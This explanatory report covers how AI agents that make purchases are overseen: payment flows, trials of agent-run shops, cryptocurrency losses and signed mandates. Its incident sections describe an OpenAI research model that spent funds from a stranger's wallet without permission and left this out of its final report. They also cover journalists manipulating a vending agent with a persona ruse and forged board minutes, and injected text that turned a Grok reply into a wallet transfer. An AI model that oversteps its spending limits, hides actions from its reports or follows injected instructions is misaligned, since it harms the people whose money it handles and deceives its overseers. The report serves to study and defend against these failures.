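# How AI agents that spend money are overseen: permissions, limits, human approval, records, liability and regulation

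## What do AI agents buy today, and how does a payment work?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions toward a goal someone gave it. Since 2025, several large companies have let agents pay for things as well as look for them. Agents now order household goods, book travel and pay for online services with the money of the person or firm they act for (the buyer). Overseeing these agents means deciding what they may buy, stopping payments that go beyond that, and settling who bears a loss. Some of the tools for this are new and technical, such as spending limits and digitally signed permissions. Others, such as the right to dispute a card payment, are decades old and were designed for human shoppers.

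### Three arrangements under one name

Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which an AI agent carries out some or all of the steps, sometimes including payment. The term covers three arrangements with quite different risks.

In the mildest case, an agent only recommends products. Someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to compare running shoes, then goes to a shop and pays in the ordinary way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many of them research products there. A poor recommendation can waste the buyer's money, but the agent never handles the payment.

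An agent can also pick the goods and prepare the order, then pay only if the buyer reviews and approves that particular purchase. Payment companies call this "human present". The two big consumer launches of autumn 2026, from OpenAI and Meta, work this way.

The agent can also pay alone ("human not present"). The buyer sets terms in advance, such as a budget, a category of goods or a period of time, and the agent buys whatever fits without anyone checking each purchase. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could eventually buy extra computing or access to online services within limits its user has set. The Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* includes Mastercard's example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services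 for a launch campaign.

Consumers who approve each purchase may before long let their agents pay without asking. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expects that consumers will at first approve most purchases through a notification. But after a thousand approvals, he said, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

### One pair of headphones, from request to refund

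Forestell illustrated Visa's plans with an example in which a customer tells ChatGPT they want wireless headphones for under $150, and the chatbot finds a pair and buys it. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began to offer in November 2026, adds an approval step between finding the headphones and buying them. It is a good system for tracing the purchase because OpenAI has described the steps in some detail.

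The buyer adds a card to the wallet once, then makes the request to a "dot", OpenAI's name for its personal agents. The dot searches shops and chooses a pair. Suppose the pair costs $129, or $141 with tax and delivery. Tyagi reported in *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* that before paying, the buyer sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, along with any available delivery or recurring-payment terms. The buyer approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and the approval leaves a record of what the buyer allowed the agent to buy.

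The next participant is the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which links the banks on both sides of a card payment and sets their shared rules. Once the buyer has approved, the network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent and the shop never see the real card number, so a thief who breaks into the shop's database finds only the substitute. Tokens can also be restricted to a specific amount at a specific merchant, as they were in OpenAI's earlier checkout system, according to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025).

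From here the purchase works like any other online card payment. The shop sends a payment request to its bank, usually through a payment processor such as Stripe or Adyen. That bank passes the request to the card network, which swaps the token for the real card number and forwards the request to the issuer (the bank or firm that gave the buyer the card). The issuer checks that the account is open, that there is enough credit and that the payment does not resemble fraud, then approves or declines the payment, normally within seconds.

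This answer is the issuer's approval, which is separate from the buyer's. A face scan shows that the buyer agreed to the purchase but does not oblige the bank to pay. Tyagi notes that wallet payments still need the issuer's approval and the merchant's acceptance. OpenAI warns that an approved payment does not necessarily mean the shop has taken the order, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* passes on the advice to check the retailer's own confirmation.

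At this point the issuer has only set aside $141 of the buyer's credit, and no money has moved. Settlement usually follows within a few days. The issuer pays the merchant's bank through the network, the bank credits the shop, and the parties take their fees along the way. The buyer pays the issuer when the bill arrives.

Because of that delay and the bank in the middle, a buyer can get a refund even when the shop refuses one. If the headphones arrive broken or the buyer does not recognise the charge, the buyer can dispute it with the issuer. In a chargeback, the issuer reverses the payment and recovers the money from the merchant's side. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet keep the card's usual protections for eligible disputes. Who should bear the loss when the agent made the mistake is a harder question of law and contract.

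The parties see very different parts of the transaction:

| Party | Part in the purchase | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Makes the request, approves, pays the card bill | Merchant, items, total, chosen card | Most of the pages the agent read and the offers it passed over |
| Agent provider (OpenAI) | Runs the agent and the wallet | The conversation, the order, the record of approval | The issuer's reasons for refusing a payment |
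| Merchant | Sells and ships the headphones | The order, the delivery address, the token | The real card number, the buyer's original request |
| Merchant's bank | Requests and receives the money | Merchant, amount, token | The conversation, the contents of the order |
| Card network | Issues the token, routes messages between banks | Merchant, amount, token, the real card behind it | The conversation, the contents of the order |
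| Issuer | Says yes or no, handles disputes | The buyer's account, merchant, amount | The conversation, the contents of the order |

Apart from the buyer, only the agent provider sees both the request and the order. The issuer can stop the payment, but it sees only the shop's name and $141. It would have seen the same payment if the dot had chosen a wired pair by mistake.

The same gap appears in Forestell's account of disputes. Visa will still ask whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He conceded that things may change when both answers are yes but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem." Visa is responding by changing its token system and the data it collects with each payment. Nobody yet knows how much that will help, because the useful evidence (what the buyer asked for and how the agent got from there to the order)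 is first held by a company that is not a party to a traditional card payment.

### A payment without a card

Agents that buy from other software often need a cheaper and faster way to pay than a card. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced the x402 protocol in 2025 for this purpose. Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex* describes x402 as a way to make autonomous payments for digital services in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar.

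The name refers to status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's basic protocol has long reserved but hardly anyone used. An agent first requests a file or other data. The server replies with code 402, a price, the token it accepts and an address to pay. Wallet software under the agent's control signs a transfer for that amount with a private key, the secret number that controls the funds, and the agent repeats its request with the signed transfer attached. The server, or an intermediary acting for it, verifies the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and the server releases the data. The exchange can take seconds, and the price can be a fraction of a cent. A card payment that small would make no sense, because the fixed part of the fee alone can be tens of cents.

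Unlike with the headphones, no card issuer reviews this payment before it happens, and the buyer cannot request a chargeback afterward. Some companies that issue stablecoins can freeze the funds at an address, but they do not handle complaints that the data was worthless. If the seller won't refund the payment, the buyer loses the money.

Any controls therefore have to act before the software signs. Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, launched tools in May 2026 that let agents hold and spend USDC within predefined limits. Crossmint combines stablecoin wallets with the card networks. Cointelegraph mentions both briefly and gives no volumes, so it is hard to say how much agents spend this way.

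### How far deployment has gone

Instant Checkout, OpenAI's first attempt at selling through ChatGPT, did not last. It opened in September 2025 and let US users buy one item at a time from Etsy sellers, with more than a million Shopify merchants due to follow. ChatGPT sent the order to the merchant's systems and the merchant took the payment, so merchants had to connect to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* allowed direct connection only for payment providers and for merchants that were in the top tier of the card industry's security standard and kept card data in their own vaults. The first way for other merchants to connect was through Stripe's tokens.

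Merchants also had to pay 4% of each sale. The Los Angeles Times reports that the process was prone to errors and that few merchants adopted it because of the fee. OpenAI retired it in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* also blames the fee, and interprets the later Visa deal as a way for OpenAI to hand responsibility for trust, fraud and disputes to a network that already handles them.

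Visa (2026) announced that deal on 10 June at its Payments Forum in San Francisco. It would in principle let an agent pay any merchant that takes Visa, whereas earlier systems had covered one retailer or a small group of enrolled merchants. The deal was still mostly infrastructure, and Axios noted that the two companies did not yet know what the service would look like to users.

Meta was first to release a consumer product. Its agent Muse became available on 8 September 2026 and pays through Link, Stripe's checkout service. The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout* explains that Link generates a one-time card for each transaction, so the buyer's real card details stay hidden. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reports that the agent can use the buyer's saved payment method at the more than one million businesses that accept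 Link directly, and that the one-time card is for shops that don't. The buyer approves the amount of each purchase in the conversation.

Muse is also the largest deployment with published figures. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week.

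There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about these numbers. Zuckerberg gave them on an earnings call, where he also said that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Also, a user who sets up an agent may not buy anything with it. If one user in ten had made a single $200 purchase, the total would be about $200 million, but it would be only $20 million if one in a hundred had.

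Stripe's own figure has the same weakness. The company said on 29 September that the number of agent purchases through Link had multiplied by 38 in a month, but, as Exame points out, it disclosed neither the number of purchases nor their value. Muse launched during that month, and a new product starting from almost nothing can produce a multiple like that.

*Correction: the last sentence above should read "A new product that starts from almost nothing can easily produce a multiple like that."*

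ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI calls it the first wallet that both hides the card from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. It is available only to US subscribers to the Pro plan who are 18 or over and have an eligible US card, and it works only in conversations with dots. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

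Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits, categories or time periods they approve beforehand. Stripe lists preset budgets for Link as a future feature. So in late 2026, letting agents pay on their own was still only planned for these mainstream consumer products.

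Many sellers do not want agents as customers. Amazon stops them from buying on its site, United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets, and Constantin lists Schwab and JPMorgan among the financial firms that block them. *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) contrasts Amazon with Shopify, which has opened its merchants' stores to Muse. Other shops block agents by accident, because their defences are designed to stop automated checkout. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) predicts that merchants will do most of the adjusting.

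Forecasts of the market vary with what the forecaster counts. An April 2026 Juniper Research report, cited by Cointelegraph, estimated agentic commerce at $8 billion worldwide in 2026 and expected $1.5 trillion by 2030, which would require spending to almost quadruple every year. EMARKETER's *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT* forecast more than $20 billion for 2026 in the US alone, and $144 billion within three years. EMARKETER's US figure can exceed Juniper's global one because it includes online sales that come through AI platforms. EMARKETER treats these sales as a first step and described true agentic commerce as largely unavailable to consumers.

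### Four failures

Even at today's volumes, the headphones purchase can go wrong in four ways that oversight has to prevent.

The agent may misunderstand what the buyer wants, such as whether "under $150" includes tax and delivery or whether a refurbished pair is acceptable. A wrong guess can lead to a mistaken payment even when the merchant did everything properly and the bank had no reason to object.

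A seller or an outsider who controls a web page the agent reads can plant text on it that steers the agent toward a more expensive product or a fake shop. This can look as if the agent simply misread the page, but whoever planted the text profits from it and will try it again on other buyers.

Someone may also impersonate the agent or steal its credentials. A shop that receives an automated order has to work out whether the software acts for the cardholder. Payment tokens reduce what a thief can take from a card purchase. A stolen private key for a stablecoin wallet is worse, because the thief can empty the wallet and no bank can reverse the transfers.

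Finally, the buyer may keep the headphones, falsely tell the issuer that the agent acted without permission, and ask for the money back. Honest victims of the other three failures will tell the issuer much the same thing, and the issuer cannot tell the false claims from the honest ones using only the shop's name and the amount of $141.

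## What has gone wrong when AI agents handled money?

Evidence on the four failures (a misunderstood request, a manipulated agent, stolen credentials or identity, and a false dispute) comes from trials and from incidents outside them. Companies and researchers have run trials in which agents kept a shop or bargained in a market, often with real money and sometimes while colleagues or journalists tried to trick them. These trials involved small sums and are well documented. Outside the trials, agents or the software around them lost money a handful of times in 2026, always in cryptocurrency. Those losses ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the accounts of them are short and sometimes contradictory.

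### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, began Project Vend. They let an AI agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. Andon Labs staff stocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

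The shop run by Claudius, an AI agent, lost money. Its steepest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in. Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, then sold them for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up costs. Employees also talked it into offering discount codes and giving items away, including one of the cubes. When an employee asked why the shop offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius conceded the point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also missed chances to profit, such as a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run the shop.

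Claudius made up the details of an account on Venmo, a US payment app, and for a time told customers to send their money there. Payment details that the model could not edit would have prevented this.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop going, moved to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and rewrote the instructions. They also gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. A second agent designed branded clothing, and a third acted as chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

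Throughout Project Vend, Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before each purchase. The project is therefore poor evidence about agents that pay without human approval. Its losses came from the selling side, through low prices, discounts, refunds and gifts. A person who approves a purchase of metal cubes cannot know that the agent will resell them below cost.

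### Procedures against an AI manager

Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was simply to force Claudius to follow procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Its prices and promised delivery times went up, but they became more realistic.

The AI chief executive, which Anthropic called Seymour Cash, did less well. Cash set sales targets and announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could go below a 50% margin. After its arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds, which cost the shop more than discounts because it returns the full price, and doubled the number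 of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Cash's management.

The evidence that required procedures work better than a supervising AI is weaker than it looks. Anthropic changed the models, instructions, tools and procedures in overlapping periods, and it says there was no clean break between the two phases. It never ran the shop with the procedures but without the other changes, so nobody can say how much of the profit came from the procedures. An inventory list that showed costs could by itself explain much of the improvement in pricing. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

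The explanation of why Cash failed is more convincing. The price-checking procedure gave the agent a fact it lacked, the supplier's price for the goods. Cash, by contrast, ran on the same model as Claudius and relied on Claudius's reports, so it added little information and had the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents responded enthusiastically. Then an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. The price-checking procedure would also have missed the legal problem.

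Project Vend suggests that a supervisor adds little protection when it runs on the same model as the agent it supervises and gets its information from that agent. Anthropic did not try a supervisor built on a different model with its own access to the accounts, so the project does not show whether AI reviewers in general can approve purchases.

### Free snacks at the Wall Street Journal

In November 2025 Anthropic offered the same system, Claudius, to the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where people had no loyalty to the company. For three weeks Claudius ran a vending machine there, which was a cabinet and a fridge on the honour system. To Vima carries the account by Joanna Stern, the Journal journalist who stocked the machine.

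At first only a few colleagues could talk to the agent, and it enforced its rules. Then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. An investigative reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a giveaway meant to last one day. The Journal's director of data journalism then falsely told it that it was breaking a company rule and had to stop charging. All prices dropped to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The Journal's headline, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, put the loss at "hundreds of dollars". The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which may account for the difference.

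After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer model, Sonnet 4.5, and added another agent, Seymour Cash. The agents ended the giveaway and for a while refused requests for lower prices. The investigative reporter then presented a forged company charter and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's approval authority and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything became free again.

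Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent had lost track of its instructions as the conversation grew longer than the model could take into account at once. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, added that the model in the trial had fewer safeguards than those Anthropic gives its customers. Both points make the trial a harsh test. However, the journalists stood to gain only snacks, and a professional fraudster would have more reason to persist. The trial also lacked two ordinary controls: a rule enforced outside the model to keep prices above cost, and a requirement that a person confirm a board document was real.

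Andon Labs has since improved its agents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break a newer agent, Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to order firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. This is encouraging but only loosely comparable with the Journal's test, because the letter seems to have backed a request for prohibited goods, which a model may refuse whoever signs for them. The Journal's forgery was used only to request free snacks.

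Vendo did worse at the ordinary part of its job. Dozens of people sent it requests at once, and it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said he doubted humans could do much better than the original vending machine, but conceded that an agent "gets a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred parallel requests.

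### Agents bargaining with agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each then got an agent and a budget of $100. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals over Slack without human approval. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

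Very little went wrong. Participants rated the fairness of the deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 favours neither side, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which looks like a simple misunderstanding. An approval step would probably have caught the mistake.

Anthropic also ran three extra copies of the market for comparison. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less, differences of 12 to 13 per cent of the average price of about $20. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an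 agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so firmer instructions did not make up for a weaker model.

Participants did not notice the disadvantage of having a Haiku agent. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 for fairness and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which is not far from chance. Nobody lost real money because of the disadvantage, since everyone had Opus in the market whose deals counted. But this kind of loss would be hard for any oversight system to catch, because the agent stays within its permission, the seller is honest, and a buyer who does not know about the loss will not complain.

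Microsoft researchers built a larger market, this time entirely simulated. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had 100 customer agents deal with 300 agents for businesses, either restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. The researchers scored a purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

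Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the wanted items. If those items cost $20 on average, the order is worth $40 to the customer. An $18 order that meets every requirement scores $22. An $18 order from a restaurant without the required parking scores minus $18, because the customer has paid for something that does not meet the need.

Agents on the leading commercial models did reasonably well by this measure. Even with imperfect search, they beat both a random choice among restaurants with the right menu and the strategy of picking the cheapest of those without checking the extras. Their weakness was that they accepted offers too quickly. Depending on the model and the market, they took the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never took the third.

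Taking the first of several equal offers costs nothing, so that rate doesn't by itself measure loss. But a related result suggests that the habit does cost money. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to a hundred, customers' total score in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that longer lists include more unsuitable businesses, whose early offers the agents then accept.

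Text that sellers write can also steer an agent's choice, though models differed widely in how well they resisted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the strongest attempt in the restaurant market worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and the strongest attempts often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

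Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that accepted the forged board minutes at the Wall Street Journal. Ignoring a misleading description in a single purchase seems easier than resisting a determined person who can try one story after another for days, so a good score on the first task is weak evidence that a model can do the second.

### Losses outside the trials

Four cases in 2026 have confirmation from someone directly involved. All concern cryptocurrency wallets, where an agent's order takes effect without an issuer's approval.

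Lobstar Wilde was an agent with its own wallet and an account on the social network X. A user asked it for 4 SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, worth about $300, to pay a medical bill. The agent instead sent more than 52 million of its LOBSTAR tokens, worth about $250,000 on paper. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* reports that, according to its developer, Nik Pash, the agent lost its record of what it owned when its session reset, and then mistook its entire holding for tokens it had just bought. Nobody had hacked it. The paper value probably overstates the loss, because selling that many tokens at once would drive the price down. A cap on the size of a single transfer, enforced by the wallet software, would have blocked the transfer, but it would not have settled whether the agent should send $300 to a stranger whose story it could not check.

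In May 2026 an outsider emptied a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The wallet came from Bankr, a service that takes trading orders in plain language and automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. The outsider got Grok to post a public reply, and Bankr's agent treated the reply as an order to transfer 3 billion tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports, citing Bankr's developer, that 80% of the money was returned. Bankr had previously blocked orders from Grok's replies to prevent this attack, but left the block out of the latest version of its agent. It restored the block after the theft.

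Neither agent in this case overstepped a formal permission. Grok posted a reply, as it routinely does, and Bankr's agent followed an order from an account entitled to give one. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists "misuse under valid authorization" as one of four main weaknesses of such systems. A system that checks only whether the right account gave the order will always approve a payment like this.

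Bankr had a worse incident about two weeks later. On 19 May it announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. It suspended all transactions and promised to repay every loss. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and that a security researcher, Yu Xian, traced $440,000 to three addresses he linked to the attacker. Bankr has not confirmed a total, and the cause is uncertain. Yu believes that the attacker again exploited the link between Grok and Bankr's agent. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his account and suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. If Allred is right, this was an ordinary theft of keys, and no change to the agent would have prevented it.

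The remaining case involved almost no money but is the most troubling of the four. On 26 June 2026, a research model inside OpenAI was assigned to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Running it cost a small fee in test tokens. The model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend, and it tried and failed to get free tokens. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model then checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases (the words that unlock a wallet) were already public, found one with enough tokens and paid the fee from it. OpenAI's logs show that the model considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report.

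OpenAI found out three months later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs. In its report on the case, OpenAI warns that a model may decide that spending someone's funds is harmless and so not ask the owner. The tokens were nearly worthless, but a model could reason the same way about a small sum of real money, and leaving the spending out of its final report would make it harder to discover. OpenAI has since blocked internet access in similar tests and set its monitoring to alert security staff at once if a model goes online without permission.

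### Where the cases fall

| Case | Money involved | Failure | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Overall loss, mainly on metal cubes | Poor judgement, and manipulation by customers | Prices tied to cost, fixed payment details |
| Wall Street Journal | More than $1,000 | Manipulation by customers | A minimum price, a person to verify documents |
| Vendo at Fortune | No reported loss | Misunderstanding: lost and misrecorded orders | A check of the agent's notes against actual orders |
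| Project Deal | About $2.50 an item, in the simulated markets | None of the four: a weaker bargainer | A way for buyers to compare results |
| Magentic Marketplace | Simulated | Poor choice of offers, and manipulation by sellers | A rule to collect several offers first |
| Lobstar Wilde | About $250,000 on paper | Misunderstanding of its own balance | A cap on each transfer |
| Grok-linked wallet | $150,000 to $200,000, of which 80% came back | Manipulation by an outsider | A block that Bankr had dropped |
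| Bankr's 14 wallets | No confirmed total | Manipulation or stolen keys | Unclear until the cause is known |
| OpenAI's research model | Close to nothing | None of the four: spending a stranger's funds | Blocked internet access, live monitoring |

Manipulation is the most common failure in these cases, partly because several of the trials invited it. The list of failures assumes that the agent spends the buyer's own money, so the OpenAI case does not fit it. In that case, the agent understood its task but took someone else's money to complete it.

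No case involves a buyer who falsely denied a purchase, which is unsurprising because the trials had no card issuer to complain to and blockchain transfers have no chargebacks.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agentic commerce that draws on 142 academic papers, protocol documents and reports, sorts the risks into five classes, including agent integrity, transaction authorisation and inter-agent trust. Agent integrity is about whether someone has corrupted the agent's decisions, as happened at the Journal. Transaction authorisation is about whether a payment stays within what the agent may do, and the cases of Lobstar Wilde and the OpenAI model belong in this class. Inter-agent trust is about whether one agent can rely on another's identity and messages, as Bankr's agent relied on Grok's.

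The other two classes concern more than the buyer. *Market manipulation* includes the danger that many agents built on similar models will react the same way to the same false news and together crash a price, even though each trade is permitted. *Regulatory compliance* includes the question of who must pass identity and money-laundering checks when software controls the account. None of the cases above seriously tests either class, although the onion contract could have become a small compliance failure.

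Mao and colleagues also trace 12 routes by which a weakness in one part of a system causes harm in another. Some routes have direct support, meaning a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment, while the researchers inferred others from related work. The route from manipulated text to an unwanted payment has direct support, and the Grok case is a clear example of it. They mark three routes as more speculative, including one in which agents collude to obtain money held in escrow.

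### Why nobody can give an error rate

Nobody keeps a common register of payments that agents got wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists the Grok theft, and the AI Incident Database lists the Journal's vending machine. Both cover all kinds of AI and depend on press reports, so small mistakes, such as an agent ordering the wrong $40 kettle, will not appear in either. OpenAI publishes a list of misbehaviour by its own models, which had 19 entries by mid-October, but much of it has nothing to do with money. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports OpenAI's view that the industry still lacks clear standards for disclosing such episodes.

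Cryptocurrency dominates the list of losses, probably because anyone can look up a strange transfer on a public blockchain and post about it within minutes. Only the buyer, the shop, the agent provider and a few banks know about a mistaken card payment, and they usually settle it among themselves.

The companies with the most purchases to study have mostly published good news. This autumn, Meta and Stripe published figures on users, average purchase and growth for Muse and Link, but nothing on wrong orders, refunds or disputes. Anthropic is a partial exception. It described its own shop's failures at length, but that shop was an experiment in its office, not a product with customers.

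The evidence is also dated, because every model in Project Vend, the Journal trial, Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace dates from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. Fortune's trial of Vendo suggests that newer agents resist crude forgeries better but still lose track of orders, though one trial with 25 journalists is weak evidence. The OpenAI case shows that newer models can fail in ways that the shop trials did not test.

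## How can a buyer set down what an agent may do?

A sentence typed to a chatbot is a weak form of permission because the shop and the bank never see it, and after a bad purchase the buyer and the agent provider can disagree about what it meant. Bankr's agent carried out a thief's order because it could check the order only against the account that sent it.

A mandate is a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay for, and on what terms. The signature is a code that software computes from the statement and a private key that only the signer holds. Other parties can check the mandate because anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

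Two published specifications describe mandates for shopping agents. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and Mastercard followed in March 2026 with Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. There is little experience with either in real purchases. To analyse AP2's security for *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) had to build their own deployment because they found no complete public one.

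### Two mandates for one purchase

AP2's current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods and prepares the order.
- The merchant sells them.
- The credential provider, for instance the company behind a digital wallet, holds the buyer's payment methods and issues the payment token.
- The merchant's payment processor collects the money.
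- The "trusted surface" is a screen that shows the buyer the terms and collects consent.

One company may play several roles, but the trusted surface has to run on ordinary code with no AI model. A manipulated model there could show the buyer one order and get a signature on another.

Suppose the buyer is present and the agent has found the headphones for a total of $141. The merchant draws up the order, signs it and sends it to the agent. The agent then drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the buyer is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and, if one is involved, the card network. The trusted surface displays the terms, the buyer approves them with a face or fingerprint scan, and the surface signs both mandates.

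Both contain the same hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the merchant's signed order. If someone adds a $5 cable to the order, the fingerprint no longer matches. This stops anyone from attaching a payment permission for headphones to a different basket.

The agent passes the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a token. The merchant receives the token and the checkout mandate, compares the mandate with the order it signed, and requests payment. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this order. Afterwards the merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

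A shop could undermine a buyer's mandate by accepting orders without one. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP, 2026), a companion standard for how agents and shops exchange orders, a shop that has agreed to use AP2 for a purchase must refuse to complete it without a checkout mandate.

### Whose key signs for the buyer

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two models for the buyer's signature. In one, an outside institution that shops already trust, such as a bank, issues a digital credential to the buyer's phone or wallet, and the mandate is signed with that credential's key. The buyer can use the same credential with many agents.

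In the other model, the agent provider collects the buyer's consent on its own screen, then signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up because the buyer needs no credential. But every shop has to decide which agent providers to trust, and the signature amounts to the provider's word that the buyer agreed. If the buyer later denies agreeing, the main evidence comes from the company whose agent may have made the mistake. AP2 requires the provider to keep the key out of the agent's reach, but a shop that receives the mandate cannot directly check whether the provider has done so.

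### Open and closed mandates

The headphones mandates above are closed, meaning they specify one particular purchase. An open mandate sets terms in advance for a purchase the buyer will not be there to approve.

To use one, the buyer tells the agent what to look for, and the agent must state its interpretation of the request. The buyer confirms this on the trusted surface, signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, and then leaves. Each mandate includes that agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key.

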